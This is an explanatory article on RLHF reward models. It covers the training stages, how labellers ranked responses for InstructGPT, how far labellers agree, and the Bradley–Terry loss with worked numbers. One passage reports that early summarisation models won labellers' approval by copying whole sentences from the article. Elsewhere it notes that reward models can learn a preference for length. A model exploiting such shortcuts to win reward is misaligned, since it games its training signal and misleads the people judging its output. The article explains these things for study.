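# Reward models trained on human rankings of several responses, and why they are not deployed on their own

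## What is a reward model, and where does it come in the making of an assistant?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that response. To create its training data, people rank several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Training adjusts the network until its numbers mostly agree with those rankings. AI companies then use the number as the score when they train a second network, the language model that the public talks to. Together, the two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and for several years they were the standard way to finish training an AI assistant.

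The public rarely deals with the reward model directly. In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, Andrej Karpathy (2023), a founding member of OpenAI, explained the stages of making an assistant to software developers. He told them that the reward model cannot be deployed because it is "not very useful as an assistant by itself".

### Language models and sampling

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of these single predictions, the definition from which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start. For a passage of three tokens it comes to

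$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

P is the probability that the language model assigns, and a, b and c are the tokens in order. The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Each additional token adds another factor.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, is why one prompt can yield many different responses. If the program draws "Although" instead of "The" early on, every later prediction changes. Even with only two plausible tokens at each of a hundred steps, the model could produce 2^100 different responses, or about 10^30. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes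 the most probable token, so the responses are practically identical and labellers (the people whom companies pay to write and judge responses) cannot usefully rank them.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system that chooses actions with certain probabilities. A language model fits this definition. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. For a given prompt, the formula above gives the probability of every possible response. Researchers therefore call the language model in training "the policy".

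### The four stages

Karpathy's talk divides the training of an assistant into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the quantities in the table. It lists three steps instead of Karpathy's four because OpenAI started with a GPT-3 that was already pretrained.

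| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text from the web, books and code | A base model, which continues any text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The base model, and about 13,000 prompts with responses that labellers wrote | A fine-tuned model, which answers prompts |
| Reward modelling | The fine-tuned model as a starting point, and labellers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts | A reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into a number |
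| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model, the reward model, and about 31,000 prompts with no human labels | The final policy, which the company releases |

Karpathy estimates that pretraining takes about 99 percent of the computing. For the largest of Meta's LLaMA models, then a recent example, his slides list 2,048 graphics processors, 21 days and roughly five million dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues documents. In Karpathy's example, a base model asked for a poem about bread and cheese may respond with more questions, since a document could well continue that way. The prompt "Here is a poem about bread and cheese:" is more likely to produce the poem. A user can also write a fake transcript between a person and a helpful assistant and let the model fill in the next line, though Karpathy calls this unreliable.

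Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same training objective, but instead of web pages, the model now learns to predict responses that labellers wrote, following long instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless. One of Karpathy's slides shows a prompt for a short introduction to the economic term "monopsony" and a labeller's response, one long paragraph that ends with its references. A few thousand such examples can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, reports that everything after pretraining used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining, and describes the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

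In the reward modelling stage, labellers compare responses instead of writing them. In Karpathy's example, the prompt asks for a program that checks whether a string is a palindrome. The fine-tuned model generates three different programs, and people rank them. The reward model is then trained to give the programs scores that match this ranking; a slide on the training step shows scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.5 for three completions of one prompt. The reward model can be smaller than the model it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to train policies with up to 175 billion.

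In the last stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so. On Karpathy's slide, a response scoring 1.0 gets a strong boost, one scoring 0.2 gets a slight boost, and one scoring −1.2 becomes less likely. The usual algorithm in this period was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. The reward model stays fixed throughout this stage, but developers can then collect new rankings of the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and resume training the policy.

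### Why learn preferences at all?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but most things people want from a machine have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write one. If the formula is only roughly right, training will often find behaviour that satisfies it but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted.

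The same problem arises with text. Summarisation researchers had long relied on ROUGE, a formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred summaries from models trained against a learned reward model to summaries from models trained against ROUGE. They also explain that training a model to imitate example summaries falls short because the objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and because it pushes the model towards the poor examples in the data as well as the good ones.

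People could give the reward themselves, without any formula, but training usually involves too much material for them to judge. A reward model makes it possible to use a small amount of human judgement to guide a very large amount of training. Ziegler and colleagues ran their policy through two million responses in training, which would take more than 33,000 hours to judge at a minute apiece. Instead, they collected 5,000 human comparisons for a task about writing style, trained a reward model on those, and used it to score the rest. Christiano and colleagues trained systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, with human feedback on less than one percent of it.

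People are asked to judge responses rather than write more of them because judging can be easier. Karpathy gives the example of a haiku about paper clips. A labeller may well be bad at writing one but can probably pick the best of a few. Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point about robots whose bodies are nothing like ours, since a person cannot demonstrate the right movement but can recognise it.

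The argument is plausible, but Karpathy offered it as one possible reason why models trained with RLHF do better than models that only imitate, and he added that the field had not agreed on an explanation. Judging is also not always quick, since he noted that comparing answers to a programming question can take people hours.

### From robots to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the one they preferred. A network learned to predict their choices, and the policy then learned from those predictions. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no reward formula. Ranking and rating had guided reinforcement learning before, but in much simpler settings.

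Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to text in 2019, using GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four continuations. On the style tasks, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarisation went less well. Even with 60,000 comparisons, the models learned to please the labellers by copying whole sentences from the article, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

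A year later Stiennon and colleagues tried summaries again, with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage of training on feedback came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

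InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed in. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. This comparison slightly overstates the reward model's contribution, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues' other results separate the two contributions. Fine-tuning on written examples beat even a carefully prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning against the reward model improved on fine-tuning. In January 2022, OpenAI made updated InstructGPT models, trained slightly differently, the default for its paying developers. It used the same methods for ChatGPT as for InstructGPT, with some changes in how it gathered the data.

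### Which of the four models can a company release?

Karpathy's talk covers four stages of training, and the reward model is the only resulting model that he ruled out deploying. He said that developers can deploy models after supervised fine-tuning, and that these are real assistants which "work to some extent", such as Vicuna-13B. Reinforcement learning also produces a model that a company could deploy, such as ChatGPT. Karpathy insisted that base models are not assistants, but he pointed out that OpenAI had offered the GPT-3 base model to developers and published GPT-2 outright. He still preferred a base model for some jobs, such as inventing many varied Pokémon names.

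His reason was usefulness. He did not call the reward model dangerous, too expensive to run, or badly trained, and he called it very useful for the reinforcement learning that follows. His claim is only about a reward model acting alone as an assistant, so it leaves open whether one could run in a product alongside a model that writes.

The four-stage recipe dates from 2022 and 2023, when Karpathy warned his audience that it was new and changing fast. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) reports that pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF still made up the production recipe at all the labs at the start of 2025. During that year, labs added another major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this stage an automatic check, such as comparing the model's output with the known answer to a mathematics problem, supplies the reward, so no model of human preferences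 is needed. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), a survey of the year's research, lists RLHF with PPO as the focus of 2022 and verifiable rewards as the focus of 2025.

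## How do people judge several responses to the same prompt?

The InstructGPT labelling task is a good one to follow from start to finish because Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from their labelling instructions, screenshots of the labelling page and prompt counts.

### From prompt to ranking

The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Customers had typed 26,584 of them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal details. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing. The median prompt length was 64 tokens.

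For each prompt, OpenAI sampled between 4 and 9 responses, most of them from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home, an example from Ouyang and colleagues. The labeller first works out what the user wanted, and skips the prompt if that is very unclear. The labeller then reads each story, rates its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answers yes/no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violence or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. After rating every story individually, the labeller ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties where two responses seemed about equally good.

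OpenAI trained the reward model only on the order of the responses. It split each ranking into pairs, dropped the ties and trained the model on which response in each pair ranked higher. The training formula doesn't include the 1–7 ratings or the yes/no answers, which Ouyang and colleagues use to evaluate finished models. If a labeller rates three stories 7, 6 and 2, the reward model learns that the first beat the other two and the second beat the third, but not that the third was far worse. The rating step may still improve the rankings, since it makes the labeller read each response before comparing them.

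The three aims in OpenAI's instructions, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, can conflict. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model learned from rankings made with different priorities from those used to judge the finished policy. Labellers also had to guess the user's intention from the prompt, and could not see where the customer meant to use the response.

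OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its own researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

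### How many comparisons does a ranking contain?

A full ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Each response can be paired with K − 1 others, but K(K − 1) counts every pair twice, so it is divided by two.

| Responses (K) | Comparisons | Possible orders, without ties | Yes/no answers needed to specify one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | about 4.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | about 18.5 |

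If no responses were tied, InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts would give about 199,000 comparisons with four responses in every ranking, and about 1.2 million with nine. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings because they speed up the work. A labeller who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and produces 36 comparisons. If different people compared those 36 pairs as separate tasks, they would have to read 72 texts in total.

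Labellers spend most of their time reading, so a further question about responses they have already read carefully takes little extra time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that labellers took an average of 419 seconds to simply choose between two long responses to a deliberately hard query, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

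However, 36 comparisons from one ranking carry less information than 36 independent judgements, because many of them follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. The last column of the table gives the most information a ranking can carry. For a strict order of nine responses, this is about 18.5 yes/no answers, roughly half of what 36 independent answers could convey.

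The real value is probably even lower, because a labeller who misses a factual mistake in one of nine responses may get up to eight comparisons wrong. All 36 comparisons also reflect one person's tastes and concern a single prompt, whereas 36 separate pairs could cover 36 prompts.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fit the training examples too closely and predicted new ones less well. Each response was used in as many as eight separate updates. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

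### Comparing and scoring

A labeller could also score each response separately. Scores seem to contain more information, since you can derive a ranking from scores but not the reverse. Yet people don't seem to compare two things by scoring each one first. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers, on tasks unrelated to AI, such as estimating distances between cities, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines. Within each task, all workers got the same questions, but some answered with numbers while others picked the larger or better of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

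Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17 percent with comparisons and 46 percent with scores. Judging taglines was the task closest to judging responses, because it is a matter of taste. Its error rate was 29 percent with comparisons and 31 percent with scores, and "error" there meant disagreement between workers. Shah and colleagues point out that one comparison yields a single bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can yield much more. In their analysis, comparisons give the better final estimate only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

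Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people judge the same AI responses in two ways. For each of 500 pairs, four workers picked the better response or called the two equal. In a separate group, four workers rated each response on its own from 1 to 7. The researchers combined three workers' judgements in each format and checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one people had picked.

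Rating and picking gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of pairs. That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45 percent of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only about 14 percent. Among pairs without a tie in either format, the two agreed about two thirds of the time. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the rating and the picking. Even within the picking format, a fourth worker matched the combined verdict of the other three only 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

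In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), each labeller rated two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The correlation is high partly because of the study's design. A person who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the 2, and the researchers had already averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair.

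Among pairs of responses with equal helpfulness ratings, direct comparison still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5 percent of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences between two decent answers, and the rankings used to train a reward model include many such pairs.

A finer scale is one remedy. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models responded to each person's opening message, and the person rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose scores because they show how strongly someone feels and can be converted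 to rankings later. They concede that using a slider takes more thought, adds noise and makes people harder to compare, since one person may give a 70 where another would give a 90.

The format of the judgements can also change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on picks and another on ratings, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 responses to new prompts. When people compared these choices with responses from an older OpenAI model, they preferred the choices 45.1 percent of the time for the model trained on picks and 39.2 percent for the model trained on ratings. When people rated responses individually, the model trained on picks no longer had an advantage.

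### Does it matter by how much one response is better?

A ranking records the same win whether the losing response had a clumsy sentence or dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this is a basic flaw in the data. In their example, one model avoids a serious medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and a second model is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the best model.

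One proposal is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements, and said that naming an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing a response. In one example where the amount was high, the rejected response is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In another where it was low, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" correctly and one is a little more formal.

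A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts are not pure noise, but the test favours the first model because it had learned the scale of the answers. Nobody actually paid the amounts, either. The impossibility proof is more persuasive than the remedy, and it applies to InstructGPT's rankings, since OpenAI collected ratings of quality but left them out of the reward model's training.

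### How often do people agree?

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a separate group who took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed on 77.3 percent. Random choices would agree half the time. Screening evidently did not increase agreement, though OpenAI had also selected for sensitivity to harmful text. The OpenAI researchers who worked on summarisation agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so expertise and familiarity with the task don't remove the disagreement.

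A simple calculation gives a sense of the noise in a single label. Suppose each pair has a better response, and each labeller picks it independently with probability q. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 72.6 percent corresponds to a q of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. But some pairs are easy and others have no right answer, so the errors would be concentrated in the close cases. OpenAI could not average them out because only one person labelled most of its comparisons, to limit costs.

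Other projects have collected more opinions per item, such as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Having that many ratings makes it possible to see whether people are split or just careless. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreement among people was close to 80 percent on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement depends heavily on how different the responses are and how a study counts ties, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean better labellers.

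People also sometimes change their judgment when they compare the same responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) examined whether people like it when an assistant uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). This included 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9 percent) where they had first called one response much better, and 17 of the 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it slightly better.

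These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they could hardly have misunderstood what the user wanted. But the study had only 75 comparisons, so the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Some of the changed judgements may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect, and the researchers took it seriously enough to use only the "much better" judgements when testing their reward model.

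*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 683 cases in the PRISM data in which one person scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first participant had no real preference to report, while the second formed an opinion on the spot and a different one the next time.

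Some of the large swings in PRISM scores may come from how people use the slider. Its points have no fixed meaning, and the same person may use it differently from one conversation to the next. If someone scores all four responses on the screen 30 points higher, their order stays the same. The swings are therefore evidence against treating the scores as exact, but they don't show that people would have ranked the responses differently.

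### What does the noise do to the data?

The effect depends on whether the errors are random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeller who judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of careful people would prefer response A, the chance that the label favours A is

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With p at 0.9 and η at 0.8, this comes to 0.82. Coin flips pull every preference towards an even split, so A still looks better than B, but by less than it should. The reward model can still learn the right order, but it needs more labels to do so and will underestimate how strong the preferences are.

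Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because collecting more labels does not average them out. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias of this kind in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The raters were judging prompts rather than choosing between responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Reward models can also learn other biases from labellers, such as a preference for long answers.

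Wang and colleagues dealt with noise by discarding doubtful cases. They allowed no ties, because they wanted labellers to look harder for differences, but labellers often disagreed. The raw preferences scored 0.489 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those were far apart, and then dropped another 22 percent where the judgements averaged zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but removing disagreement was bound to raise a measure of agreement. The cleaned data are easier to learn from, but they contain fewer close calls, where a reward model most needs guidance. OpenAI's decision to drop ties from the InstructGPT data had a similar effect at an earlier stage.

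### Checking labellers and paying for care

A manager cannot simply mark a labeller's choices right or wrong, since two careful people may prefer different responses. Usually, an expert judges a sample of the same pairs, and the manager checks how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues calculated how large the sample must be to tell a fully careful labeller from one who is careful only 80 or 90 percent of the time. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the expert must judge roughly 100 to 500 pairs, even under generous assumptions. If a labeller does 1,000 pairs a week, that is about a tenth to a half of the week's work. The fourth dataset, in which one response was usually much better, needed far fewer pairs.

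Their alternative is to slip some pairs in twice and see whether the labeller gives the same answer. Under their model, the chance of a match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Here δ is the chance that a careful labeller, who has read both responses properly, still guesses the second time. If δ is 0.1, a labeller who is careful 95 percent of the time will match about 93 percent of the time, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time will match 86 percent. The check needs no expert, and a labeller with unusual tastes can pass it.

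The formula requires δ to be small. Liu and colleagues assume that it is, but the October 2026 figures give reason to doubt this. With a match rate of 68 percent, η(1 − δ) is only 0.36. Either the ten participants were careless on most pairs, or careful people waver a great deal when two responses are close. The formula does not separate these two explanations, so a company that used it on close pairs might penalise people for honest uncertainty. Duplicating pairs with a clear winner would make the check fairer.

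Repeating a comparison also fails to reveal a labeller who is consistently wrong, such as one who always picks the response on the left. Swapping the two responses the second time exposes that habit. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this method in a task where people rated how similar two responses were, and added pairs of identical responses to check whether they were paying attention. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Different people agreed with each other much less, especially on similarity of meaning. People can therefore judge consistently while understanding the question differently, so consistency checks won't find a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "friendly".

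Some projects try to prevent careless work instead of detecting it later. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 labellers compared pairs of long research reports. They wrote down what the query asked for, read both reports in full and compared them on four criteria before choosing one and giving a reason. Pairs that a labeller marked as low confidence could be judged again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead removed 151 of 972 judgements after collecting them, because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour.

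Labellers are usually paid a flat rate. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour, Kirk and colleagues £9, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* $14. A flat rate gives labellers no financial reason to take more care than they need to keep the job. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of bonus in theory: a fixed sum for passing a quality threshold, and a payment proportional to measured quality. Both fall short of what a company could achieve if it could observe every labeller's effort, but the shortfall shrinks faster with the proportional bonus as more pairs are checked. Checking 400 pairs instead of 100 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with the proportional bonus, and to a little under half with the fixed sum. Either bonus rewards whatever the check measures, so if the check is whether labellers agree with their own earlier choices, one who always picks the longer response will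 earn the full bonus.

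## How does a ranking become a score?

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to one prompt from best to worst: A, B, C, D. The ranking contains no numbers, but the reward model has to give each response a numerical score, and later score responses that no labeller has seen. During training, the model scores the four responses. A program then calculates how probable the labeller's choices would be if people chose according to those scores, and adjusts the model to make those choices more probable.

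### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model converts the text it reads into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each token gets one vector, which encodes that token together with the text before it. The last layer of the model, called the unembedding layer, turns a vector into one number for every token that could come next, which makes 50,257 numbers in GPT-3. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one that has a single output:

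$$r(x, y) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the score. The h's are the d entries of the vector at the last token, and the w's and b are the new layer's weights. If the vector has 4,096 entries, the old layer has about 206 million weights and the new one has 4,097. The layers underneath stay in place, so nearly all of the network starts with the weights it learned as a language model. Training adjusts the new layer and usually the layers underneath too.

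The score comes from the last token because the model reads from left to right. Only the vector at the end can reflect the whole response, including a mistake in the final sentence. The code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds the last real token of each text, skipping the filler tokens that pad short texts to the length of long ones.

Companies have built reward models from different kinds of language model. Meta built the ones for its Llama 2 assistants from versions of the assistants themselves. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model lacking the assistant's knowledge could end up favouring made-up facts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta started from the pretrained model instead for Llama 3. Wang and colleagues got better results from a model that already followed instructions than from the corresponding base model.

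The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that starts from the supervised fine-tuned model. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues explain that the final reward model instead started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". They found similar results with the other starting points, so the choice made little difference, at least for InstructGPT.

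The reward model's size mattered more. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could predict new comparisons better than those with 6 billion, but their training was less stable, and running them during reinforcement learning would have taken far more compute. The smaller models trained reliably across a wide range of settings and led to equally good policies in early experiments.

### From two scores to a probability

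The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, which would make no sense as strengths, so researchers set each strength to e raised to the power of the score, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first term then leaves only the difference between the scores:

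$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, a gap of 2 to 88 percent, and a gap of 3 to 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero.

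The formula also converts preferences into a gap between scores. If three labellers in four prefer A to B, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(3/1), or about 1.1. A company usually has only one judgement of each pair, so it cannot calculate the gap this way. The network has to estimate it from many judgements of other, similar responses.

The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions. It uses one curve for all labellers and subjects, and it rules out circular preferences, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and says it is valuable because it gives a simple loss.

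### The loss, worked through

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing, and training tries to lower it. For one comparison, the reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the network gives the human's choice a probability close to 1, the loss is close to 0. Confident mistakes produce a large loss: it is about 5.0 when the network scores the wrong response 5 points higher, and still 0.007 when it scores the right one 5 points higher. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome, with the difference between two scores as the input.

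Say that before training, the network gives A, B, C and D the scores 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and −0.5. It has B and C the wrong way round. The labeller's ranking contains six comparisons:

| Preferred, rejected | Score gap | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push on the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| A, D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
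| B, C | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The mean loss is 0.458, which is better than the loss of 0.693 that a network would have on every pair if it gave all four responses the same score.

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability of the labeller's choice. The larger the slope, the more strongly a comparison raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The misordered pair, B and C, has the largest slope, more than three times that of A and D, which the network already separates well. B and C also account for over a third of the total loss.

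Each response takes part in three comparisons, and the total push on its score is the sum of the pushes from all three. The comparisons with C and D push B up by 0.622 and 0.378, and the comparison with A pushes it down by 0.269, for a total of 0.731 upwards. The totals for the other responses are 0.829 upwards for A, 0.731 downwards for C and 0.829 downwards for D.

Training makes many small adjustments, but a single large one shows the effect. If we divide the totals by six, the number of comparisons, and take a step of size three, the scores become about 1.41, 0.37, 0.13 and −0.91. They are now in the right order, and the mean loss falls to 0.295. In a real network, the four scores cannot be moved separately, because the program adjusts weights that affect the scores of every response to every prompt. These shared weights also mean that what the network learns from A can apply to responses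 that were not in its training data.

Correctly ordered pairs also change the scores, which is why A's score rose even though it was already the highest. If this ranking were the only data, training could keep lowering the loss forever by spreading the four scores further apart. In a large dataset, conflicting judgements limit the spread, because a wide gap produces a large loss whenever a labeller prefers the response with the lower score.

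### Why comparisons from one prompt stay together

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the model overfit because it was trained on the same texts repeatedly. The six comparisons in the example involve only four texts, so one pass through a shuffled list would update the network on response A three separate times, or K − 1 times with K responses.

The reward model was very sensitive to repetition. A second pass over the data clearly made it worse at predicting new comparisons. Shuffling the comparisons into one list causes repetition even within the first pass, because each response appears in several comparisons. A network trained on the same text several times can lower its loss by memorising that text, without learning what made it good.

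Keeping the comparisons from one prompt together prevents this. The network scores the K responses once each, the program calculates the loss of every pair from those K scores, and the average of the losses produces a single update:

$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the example, this is the 0.458 calculated above. Response A still contributes to three comparisons, but they all use the same score, and the network changes once instead of three times. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and predicted new comparisons much better.

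Grouping all the comparisons from one prompt also saves computation. Most of the computation is in the forward pass, in which the network reads a prompt and response and produces a score. Ouyang and colleagues count K forward passes for a prompt with K responses, instead of K(K − 1)/2, so nine responses need 9 passes instead of 36. The saving is larger if the program would otherwise process both responses afresh for every pair, which would take 72 passes. The final InstructGPT reward model trained on 64 prompts at a time, which meant up to 2,304 comparisons in one update.

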